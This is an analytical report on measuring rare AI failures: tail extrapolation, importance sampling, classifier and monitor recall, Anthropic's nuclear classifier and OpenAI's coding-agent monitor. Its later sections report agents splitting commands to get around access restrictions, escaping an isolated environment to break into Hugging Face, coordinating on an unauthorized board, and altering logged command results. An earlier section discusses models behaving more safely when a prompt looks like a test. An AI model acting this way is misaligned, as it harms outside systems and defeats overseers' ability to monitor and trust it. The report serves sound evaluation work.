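| Worst queries missing from the 1,000 | Highest probability left in the test | Least-squares forecast for the worst of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 32% |
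| 1 | 1.4% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The forecast falls mainly because the line becomes flatter. The highest scores in a sample are usually much farther apart than those just below them. Without the highest scores, the analyst sees only the small gaps and concludes that the probabilities have almost stopped rising.

This error is much larger than the ordinary uncertainty of the fit. With only ten scores, the slope is uncertain by at least about a third, but slopes of 0.17 and 0.33 would still give forecasts of 20% and 46%. The estimated frequency of very dangerous queries is even further off. After the removal, the fit implies that about one query in 50 trillion has an elicitation probability above 32%, when the true figure is one in 100,000.

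The remedy is the same as for old floods that left no measurement. If the evaluator knows that ten queries are missing and that all were worse than the rest, the ten highest remaining scores get ranks 11 to 20 out of 1,000 instead of 1 to 10 out of 990. The fitted line is then exactly right, and the forecast returns to 32%. A count of blocked queries is useful even without their elicitation probabilities, provided they were the worst ones.

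Jones and colleagues filtered out every query that contained the answer's keyword, to represent an attacker who doesn't already know the answer. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it removed these queries from both the test and the simulated deployment. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well the forecast would do if real users sent such queries.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability without assuming a shape for the tail. As Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain, the analyst samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, and then weights each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. With *p* for the original model, *q* for the altered one and *N* sampled outputs *x*, the estimate is

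(1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful outputs.

For a language model, the analyst can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities of successive words.

Suppose a model answers a certain query harmfully once in 10,000 times. A direct sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If an altered version of the model answers harmfully half the time, about 250 of its 500 answers will be harmful. Provided the alteration made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about five million answers to be as precise.

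Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the altered version by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They use the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove it to make refusals rarer. To keep the altered version close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original model finish an answer that the altered one began.

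One study tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally matched the probabilities from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

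The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful output. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would be left out about 90% of the time. If it stayed in, its direct estimate would be at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true value. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of accuracy below about 1 in 10,000, although Angell and colleagues report some estimates as low as 5 in a trillion.

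They also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. One request had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful output from Phi-4, but its most harmful rewording had a 19% chance. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from people who ask for the same thing differently.

### Under-coverage

An altered model can produce many harmful outputs and still miss the kind that matters most. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the term under-coverage for cases where the altered model gives some harmful outputs too little probability relative to how often the original model produces them.

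Suppose the harmful answers in the earlier example come in two forms. The original model gives plain instructions 2 times in 100,000 and instructions hidden in a story 8 times in 100,000. The altered version gives plain instructions half the time and instructions hidden in a story once in 10,000. A plain answer has a weight of 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004, and a story has a weight of 0.00008/0.0001 = 0.8.

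About 95% of batches of 500 outputs contain no story. These batches give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, which is five times too low. If a batch contains one story, that story adds 0.8/500 = 0.0016 to the estimate, making it 16 times too high. The average over all possible batches is exactly right, but a developer normally has only one batch, whose estimate will probably be too low.

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error:

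(standard error / true probability)² = (1/N) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r).

Here *r* is the share of the altered model's outputs that are harmful. *D* measures how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the two models, and is zero if the mixes are identical. In the example *D* is about 3,200, so the standard error is 3.6 times the true probability. Direct sampling of 500 outputs has a standard error of 4.5 times the true probability, so making half of the altered model's outputs harmful has brought almost no benefit.

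If the batch contains no story, all its harmful outputs have the same weight, which makes the estimate look precise. Yang and colleagues point out that observed weights can't guarantee coverage of harmful outputs that never appeared. An estimate of *D* from the batch would also be much too low, because *D* here depends mostly on the stories.

Their own method trains the altered model to produce the event and penalizes it for moving too far from the original. The training needs a signal that correlates with the event, but no examples of the event. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. In these tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in the output, which the researchers chose because they could verify its probability. The result doesn't establish that the gain would be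 similar for harmful answers, which can take many more forms.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers with the original model rather than an altered one, pause partway, and copy the unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful. The copies share the weight of the answers they replace, so the estimate is right on average however the researchers choose which answers to copy. Developers can also reuse the samples if they later change the definition of harm. But a single batch can still give a poor estimate. If stories look harmless until their last lines, for example, the method will make few extra copies of them.

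Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling over queries instead of outputs often finds no query that triggers the rarest events, and so gives an estimate of zero. The logarithmic error is then infinite, and a comparison that drops such cases would hide the worst failures. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When they penalized underestimates heavily, a method that tends to overestimate could score better than a less biased one.

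### Comparing the assumptions

Jones and colleagues estimate the danger of untried queries, while Angell and colleagues estimate the danger of unseen outputs from queries already tried. The methods can therefore be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities for the test queries, then using the line through the highest scores to extend those estimates to a larger number of queries.

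The extrapolation assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the range tested, but the test doesn't have to include the worst query. Importance sampling makes no assumption about the tail's shape, but the altered model must produce every important kind of harmful output often enough to appear in the sample. Importance sampling also usually requires access to the model's word probabilities, and the method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights.

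In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared extrapolation and reweighting on the same failures. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. To make these failures common, they reversed the training's change to the model's word probabilities, then pushed the probabilities further in the reverse direction.

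They extrapolate over the strength of this push, not the number of queries, and assume that the logarithm of the failure rate falls linearly as the push weakens. They measured the failure rate at one strength and calculated the slope by averaging how fast the log-probability of each of those failures changes with the push. Reweighting used the same sample of 1,024 outputs. The table gives five of their twelve results for longer pieces of code. "Coverage" is the share of the directly observed failures whose code also appeared among the amplified ones.

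| Failure rate by direct count | Coverage | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted rate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

With little coverage, reweighting estimates were far too low or far too high, as in the example with stories. In the first row, the 95% interval for reweighting was only 0.008 to 0.02, because resampling a batch can't account for failures that the batch doesn't contain. With nearly complete coverage, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation. A developer can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because measuring it requires the large direct sample that both methods are meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates would still show that at least one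 of them is wrong.

The extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 targets, including shorter pieces of code. This is a good result for rates as low as a few in 100,000, but all the targets came from one model and a small set of coding tasks.

Any estimate of deployment risk also depends on which queries people will send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define an artificial distribution of prompts and estimate how often they cause extreme behavior, such as very long answers. Their method needs only the model's replies, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated probabilities changed substantially with the choice of distribution. Eshra and colleagues present them as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of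 how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

### Models that react to signs of a test

A model may behave more safely when a prompt looks like part of a test. The test can then include every dangerous query and still underestimate how likely each one is to produce a harmful output in real use.

Suppose a model refuses in 999 of 1,000 samples because the prompt looks like a test, and in the remaining one it responds as it would in deployment. Every measured elicitation probability is a thousandth of its deployment value. In the earlier example, with all 1,000 queries present, the highest measured probability is 0.0028% instead of 2.8%. A line through the first and tenth scores forecasts 0.14% for the worst of 100,000 queries, compared with 32% in deployment. Knowing the correct ranks doesn't help, because no queries are missing. If the model refuses every time, all the measured probabilities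 are zero and can't be extrapolated.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it still estimates the rate of harm under test conditions. Altering the model might stop it from reacting to the test and make harmful outputs common, but the weights use the original model's probability of each output given the test prompt. The harmful outputs are useful evidence of what the model can produce, but not of how often it would produce them in deployment.

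Using real queries would reduce the difference between test and deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and tracking the highest elicitation probabilities after launch. Live queries need not contain signs of a test, but a harmful answer to one can reach a user.

### Errors in the judge

The estimates also depend on the judge, the program that labels each output as harmful or harmless. Let *s* be the judge's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. For a query with a true probability *p* of a harmful output, the measured probability is

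s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs at random, the line through the first and tenth scores in the example forecasts 21% instead of 32%. The forecast is much worse if the judge always misses one kind of harm, because queries that produce mainly that kind then get very low scores. The effect is similar to removing those queries from the test.

As with the flags on ozone readings, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when the event is rare. Importance sampling doesn't reduce the error they cause. In the earlier example, harmless outputs make up nearly all of the original model's answers but only half of the altered model's, so each harmless output has a weight of about 2. One false alarm among 500 outputs therefore adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability of 0.0001.

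Comparing importance sampling with direct sampling doesn't reveal the judge's errors if both methods use the same judge, as in the study by Angell and colleagues. They warn that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that escapes detection. The keyword check that Jones and colleagues used can count a safety warning as harmful because it names the ingredient, and it misses useful instructions that use another word for it.

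Reichherzer and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a parser or executable tests to label code. Most harmful text has no such test, so developers have to check the judge against outputs that people have labeled. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need it to raise no false alarms on about 300,000 harmless outputs. They could reuse this check for many queries, but for a single query it could require more labeling than importance sampling saves.

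## A nuclear-weapons classifier built without the real dangerous examples

Developers can test a detector on real dangerous cases only if someone is allowed to store those cases and show them to the testers. Secrecy, privacy or law sometimes prevents this. The data are then truncated, and developers usually substitute artificial cases written to resemble the missing ones.

Anthropic built a nuclear-weapons classifier without the real dangerous examples, working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 they announced the classifier, which sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into "concerning" and "benign".

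### What each side withheld

The NNSA knows which questions would help someone build a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the conversations that people hold with its model Claude, but it has to protect its users' data. As Anthropic describes it, the two sides worked around these limits as follows:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, which means that they tried to get dangerous answers out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that this began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before.
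2. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate possible weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
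5. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the synthetic prompts were used for training and testing. Anything the prompt writers overlooked could therefore be missing from both.

### The published test

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It gives the size of the test only as "hundreds", but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300, citing a company spokesperson.

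These figures are enough to estimate how many prompts were concerning and how many were benign. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt. The misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. If all of the 300 or more prompts were scored, the smallest test that fits the rounded percentages has about 230 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and about 85 benign ones.

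| Measure | Published figure | Probable count | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.8% | 218 of 230 | 91% to 97% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0 of 85 | at most 3.5% |

A slightly larger test would hardly change these limits. The recall estimate is fairly precise, but showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% requires 299 benign prompts, and the test had only 85.

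The difference between a false alarm rate of 0% and 3.5% matters because real weapons questions are rare. Suppose the classifier processes a million nuclear conversations, 1,000 of them dangerous, and catches about 948 of the dangerous ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it also flags about 100 harmless conversations, so nine flags in ten are correct. At 3.5%, it flags about 35,000 harmless conversations, and one flag in 38 is correct. A test on 85 benign prompts has a 99% chance of producing no false alarms at the lower rate and still has a 5% chance at the higher one.

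The intervals also assume the prompts are independent, which is doubtful because they were generated from a shorter list of examples. If the 230 concerning prompts were ten variations on each of 23 examples, and the classifier treated all variations of an example alike, the test would amount to 23 cases with about one miss. The interval for recall would then run from 78% to almost 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how many examples it started from, or whether the final figures come from prompts it hadn't used in earlier rounds of refinement.

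### False alarms after deployment

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. It says the classifier performed well there but gives no rates. It also acknowledges that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones.

The main surprise came when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that only discussed those events. As with the ozone limit, the harmless population had changed while the detector stayed the same. Anthropic had taken the test result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Discussions of weapons in the news fall outside those three groups and share much of their vocabulary with dangerous questions.

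A second tool, hierarchical summarization, resolved these cases by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The added context made it clear that people were discussing current events. Anthropic therefore didn't have to change the classifier's threshold, a step that might have reduced recall.

However, the second stage can also dismiss correct alarms. If the summaries wrongly cleared 5% of the dangerous conversations that the classifier had caught, recall would fall from 94.8% to about 90% (0.948 × 0.95). The summaries might be especially likely to clear a conversation in which someone presents a weapons question as curiosity about the news. Anthropic reports that the summaries cleared harmless conversations, but not how they performed on dangerous ones.

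Anthropic's one example of a correct alarm in deployment comes from its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts. This is better evidence than another round of the original test, because the red-teamers didn't know about the classifier, but they were still employees imagining an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many of their prompts went unflagged, and you can't calculate recall from correct alarms alone, because of verification bias.

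### What synthetic examples can establish

A synthetic prompt can show a weakness conclusively, because a classifier that misses a realistic dangerous question has failed regardless of who wrote the question. Anthropic presumably learned from the 12 or so misses where to improve the classifier. The prompts also drew on a year of red-teaming by people who understand weapons, which is a better basis than guesswork.

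The successes are weaker evidence. They support an estimate of recall on the kinds of question that the authors thought of, phrased about as plainly as the authors phrased them. Let *w* be the share of real dangerous conversations that belong to kinds the authors left out. The overall recall is then

(1 − w) × recall on imagined kinds + w × recall on omitted kinds.

If *w* is 30% and recall on the imagined kinds is 94.8%, overall recall could be anywhere from 66%, if the classifier misses all the omitted kinds, to 96%, if it catches them all. Ten thousand more synthetic prompts would narrow the estimate for the imagined kinds but leave this range almost as wide. The test also doesn't provide an estimate of *w*.

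Synthetic cases don't calibrate the scores either. About 73% of the test prompts were concerning because Anthropic chose that mix. The formula for correcting the odds after selective loss can't be used when the probability of keeping a real dangerous case is zero. A score of 0.7 on such data doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of danger in real traffic. The overall accuracy of 96.2% also depends on the mix. In traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that labeled everything benign would be 99.9% accurate.

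### When the training anomalies are unrepresentative

When some kinds of anomaly are left out of the data, a detector's performance on them goes unmeasured. Training on such an unrepresentative set can also make the detector worse at finding the omitted kinds. Ye, Chen and Zheng demonstrated this with small neural networks in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), well before current language models.

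The study compared detectors that learn only from normal data with versions that also learn from labeled anomalies of one kind. One of its data sets contains measurements of the radio spectrum used by mobile phones, covering normal use and four kinds of attack. Each detector's threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate on normal use. The table shows average recall for Deep SVDD, which scores each item by its distance from the center of the normal data, and Deep SAD, the version that also learns from labeled anomalies. Deep SAD trained on 20,000 normal measurements and 2,000 from one narrowband attack.

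| Kind of attack | Normal data only | With one narrowband attack added |
|---|---|---|
| The narrowband attack used in training | 3% | 99% |
| Narrowband attack with a different signal | 2% | 93% |
| Wideband attack, signal path blocked | 99% | 38% |
| Wideband attack, no blockage | 99% | 50% |

If the four attacks were equally common, the added examples would raise average recall from 51% to 70%, so they were useful overall. But a developer who had only narrowband attacks to test with would see nearly perfect detection and miss the loss on wideband attacks. The false alarm rate would not reveal the loss either, because the threshold holds it at 5% in both cases.

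The harm depended on how closely the training anomalies resembled normal data. In a set of clothing images where tops were normal, adding shirts as the known anomaly raised recall on coats from 14% to 92% but cut it on boots from 92% to 29%. Adding sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised recall on sandals from 30% to 99% and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to the normal data changes how the detector scores everything more than training on distant ones does. An equal mix of shirts and sneakers prevented the loss on boots, but recall on trousers still fell from 32% to 5%.

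Later work on images supports the same conclusion. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) trained a classifier to recognize anomalous digits using only blue anomalies. A second network then altered each anomaly until the classifier classified it as normal. The altered blue zero looked roughly normal, but the altered cyan five and yellow eight did not, which suggests that the classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous and ignore the other colors. The method reveals this kind of bias only if an analyst already has a cyan or yellow digit to test.

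The nuclear classifier faces the less favorable condition because the hardest dangerous questions resemble legitimate engineering ones, but that doesn't show that it has the same fault. It is probably built on a large language model, in which case it starts with broad knowledge of the subject and may recognize kinds of questions missing from its training examples. Anthropic could test this by leaving one category of synthetic prompts out of training, measuring recall on it, and repeating the process for each category. This version of the artificial clipping test would overestimate recall on the kinds of questions that were actually omitted if they are stranger than any category on the list.

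### Testing without releasing the examples

The most direct remedy is for cleared experts to run the classifier on classified prompts inside a secure facility and release only the number of misses. If it caught all of 59 independently drawn prompts, its recall on that kind of prompt would be above 95% with 95% confidence. The red-teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet shows that a company and an agency can arrange such access. The published test of the classifier used synthetic prompts, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs on the questions that worry the NNSA most.

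Secure testing may miss some dangerous requests, because experts know the physics better than they know how an amateur or a foreign agent would phrase a request to a chatbot. It also depends on good relations between the developer and the government. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A classifier needs new tests whenever its developer changes it or people change how they ask, so a single test before such a break would soon be out of date.

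An agency and a company could each share classifier scores without sharing the text behind them. The agency could return the scores on secret prompts, which would show near misses that wouldn't appear in a pass-or-fail count. The company could share scores from private conversations, which would help to set the threshold. But a developer who learns only that prompt 41 scored 0.2 can't tell why the classifier missed it or whether the label was right. Someone with access to the text has to diagnose the failure and describe it in terms that the developer may read. The risk indicators serve roughly this purpose.

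Developers can show anyone the whole test if it uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous conversations. They could write conversations about an innocuous technical process that copy the structure of dangerous ones, for example by having the user hide their purpose or split one task into many small questions. The results may apply to real nuclear conversations if the classifier relies on such patterns, but they won't if it relies mainly on nuclear vocabulary, and a developer would need the real prompts to find out which it uses. Stand-ins are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating recall.

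### The case for withholding, and its price

Better examples would make an estimate of recall more accurate, but the argument for secrecy is that the potential harm from a leak outweighs this benefit. A leaked collection could help someone build a weapon and would show attackers which questions the classifier looks for, and the leak could not be undone. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its approach, warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards", and releases such material only after domain experts have reviewed it.

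Work based only on public sources can still be dangerous. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only published sources. The government then classified the design, and the Atomic Energy Act barred anyone from distributing it. A company that tried to make its synthetic cases fully realistic, with answers as well as questions, might likewise produce material it could not lawfully share.

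These are good reasons to keep the texts secret, but outsiders then have to rely on two organizations with an interest in the project's success. Other companies can't compare their classifiers with Anthropic's on the same prompts. If they adopt the same indicators, as Anthropic hopes, a question that the indicators don't cover could get past every company's classifier.

Much of this problem is avoidable, because Anthropic could keep the texts secret and still publish the number of concerning and benign prompts, the number of red-team prompts that the classifier missed, and the share of flags in deployment that turned out to be harmless. None of these figures would help anyone design a weapon. Recall for each type of question would be even more useful, but riskier to publish, because it would show attackers where the classifier is weakest.

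## OpenAI's coding-agent monitor: a top severity level with no real cases

Secrecy kept real dangerous conversations out of the published test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents lacks real dangerous cases because no real conversation reached the highest severity level in its first five months. Either such cases didn't occur or the monitor missed them, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts alone.

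A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files to complete a programming task. OpenAI's staff use such agents on company systems, where some agents can inspect and try to change the code of the safeguards that restrict them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI presented in March 2026. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the whole record of a session, called a trajectory, which includes the messages, the commands and their results, and the chain of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons).

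The monitor assigns each session a category and a severity level within 30 minutes after it ends, and people review the suspicious cases. The highest level is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent works toward a hidden goal of its own. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest, mainly from custom or local setups, could still be almost 10,000 of every 10 million trajectories.

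Over the five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, about seven a day, and many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also led to improvements. In one case, an agent tried to get around an access restriction by splitting a suspicious command into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

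### Agreement with employee reports

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a weak test of recall because employees report only the misconduct they notice, which is probably also easier for the monitor to detect.

Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misconduct. In 100 of them the agent does something obvious, such as deleting a colleague's files, and in the other 900 it hides what it does. Employees report 50 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and a tenth of the hidden ones will flag all 50 reported sessions, but it will catch only 190 of the 1,000, a recall of 19%.

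The monitor also found incidents that employees hadn't reported. This shows that employees miss some cases, but it doesn't show how many cases both employees and the monitor miss. OpenAI reports that the monitor performed perfectly on a staged test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says the test is easier than real use in several respects. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in open-ended real traffic.

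### Bounds from zero alerts

Zero alerts still put an upper limit on the rate of dangerous trajectories. Let *N* be the number of trajectories, ρ the rate at which dangerous ones occur, and *r* the monitor's recall at the highest level. Each trajectory then triggers a correct top-level alert with probability ρr. The chance of no such alert in *N* independent trajectories, (1 − ρr)^N, falls to 5% when Nρr is about 3. The 95% upper bound is therefore

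ρ ≤ 3/(N × r).

The table uses 10 million trajectories, a cautious reading of "tens of millions".

| Recall at the highest level | Upper bound on the rate | Dangerous trajectories expected in 10 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

With a recall of 1, the absence of alerts would mean that no dangerous trajectory occurred, and the bound of 3 in 10 million would matter only for predicting future ones. With a recall of 0.1, as many as 28 dangerous trajectories could have occurred and the chance of seeing no alerts would still be above 5%. More traffic lowers the bound on the rate, but the value in the last column stays at 3/r for any *N*. Only better evidence about recall, which at this level comes from staged cases, can lower that value.

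The formula also assumes that trajectories are independent. A new model or a faulty task can trigger dangerous behavior in many agents at once, so such behavior may come in bursts. For estimating how often bursts occur, the sample is five months of use rather than 10 million trajectories. Even if the monitor detects every burst, seeing none in five months gives an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 a month. OpenAI could therefore have seen no bursts in that time even if the average rate was about one every seven weeks.

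### Auditing the trajectories that nobody flagged

Reviewing only flagged trajectories leads to verification bias, which medical researchers also face when most of the patients who get a definitive examination had tested positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. It requires definitive results for some of the patients who tested negative and extrapolates from them to all who did.

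For the monitor, let *K* be the number of confirmed dangerous cases among the flagged trajectories, *U* the number of unflagged trajectories, and *m* the share of dangerous cases in an audited sample of the unflagged ones. Then

recall = K / (K + U × m).

The correction assumes that, among trajectories with the same monitor result, the choice of which ones to check doesn't depend on whether they are dangerous. Random selection ensures this, but checking the sessions an engineer happened to find odd doesn't.

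Suppose the monitor screens 10 million trajectories, reviewers confirm 100 dangerous cases among those it flags, and they then audit 10,000 unflagged ones at random. If the audit finds one dangerous case, the monitor missed an estimated 1,000, for a recall of about 9% (100/1,100). With only one case to go on, the 95% range is 25 to 5,600 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 2% to 80%. If the audit finds none, there could still be about 3,000 missed cases, which would put recall at 3%.

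To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to audit about 300,000 unflagged trajectories and find no dangerous cases. That is 300 times the number of moderate alerts in OpenAI's five months of monitoring.

Reviewers can use their time better if the monitor also gives each trajectory a numerical score. Suppose the monitor missed 1,000 cases, and 900 of them are among the 100,000 unflagged trajectories with the highest scores. An audit of 10,000 of those trajectories would find about 90 cases, each representing ten, which gives a fairly precise estimate of 900. The other 100 cases are among the 9.9 million lower-scoring trajectories. An audit of 10,000 of these would probably find none, and the upper bound on missed cases in this group would still be about 3,000. An agent that hides its conduct well is most likely to be in this second group.

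The auditors' own errors also distort the estimate of missed cases. If they wrongly label one harmless trajectory in 10,000 as dangerous, the estimate will include, on average, 1,000 missed cases that don't exist. They should therefore check every trajectory they label dangerous several times, which is practical because there will be few. If they overlook half of the dangerous cases, the estimate will be half the true number.

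### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

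The attack came from a research workload, and OpenAI says in its technical report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding instead. The five months without a top-level alert had also ended by March. The 700 cases are therefore not failures of the coding monitor, and the incident does not give a direct estimate of that monitor's recall.

It does show why a bound from coding sessions may not apply to other work. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its original level with the instructions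 and software that customers use. A rate measured under one set of conditions could therefore be more than 100 times too low for another.

Other detectors did cover the research systems. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a cybersecurity tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the same hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to that service. They closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alarm would count as a success in a calculation of recall, although it didn't prevent the attack.

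OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a separate set of failures, disclosed that same month. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it with new safeguards, including monitoring of whole trajectories. Evaluations before release are separate from monitoring during use, so these failures don't show that the coding monitor missed anything either.

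### How complete the records were

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. To check for gaps, its investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because many were missing small pieces.

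Random audits can correct for verification bias, and this one sampled records instead of alarms. Its precision is limited. If the investigators had found 92 of the 100 messages, for example, the 95% range would be 85% to 96%. The sample also came from one message board, so it couldn't measure communication elsewhere, though separate searches suggested that other channels carried only a small share.

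In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered the recorded result of at least one command. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may refer to different runs or logs, and METR had not read OpenAI's report before publication. The difference matters because an agent that can falsify the commands and results a monitor relies on can lower its own score. The agents did not appear interested in falsifying their chains of thought, where they often described their plans openly.

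### Changes to monitoring and severity levels

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the urgency to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

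OpenAI's response rules now also require the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, to page staff at any hour. If staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Japan's tsunami rules similarly treat an inconclusive check as a sign that the estimated magnitude is too low. Under the 30-minute rule, the June alarm would probably have stopped the test if it had reached the highest level.

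OpenAI is also writing severity-based triggers for attempts to cross boundaries and for unauthorized coordination between agents. Its plan includes no numerical thresholds, old or new, and doesn't specify whether the coding monitor's highest level has a new definition. The examples suggest a shift from judging motives to judging actions. In March, OpenAI's example of the highest level was scheming. The agents in July were mainly trying to pass their test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. A reviewer looking for hidden goals might have rated the attack below the highest level, but a rule about breached boundaries would apply regardless of motive.

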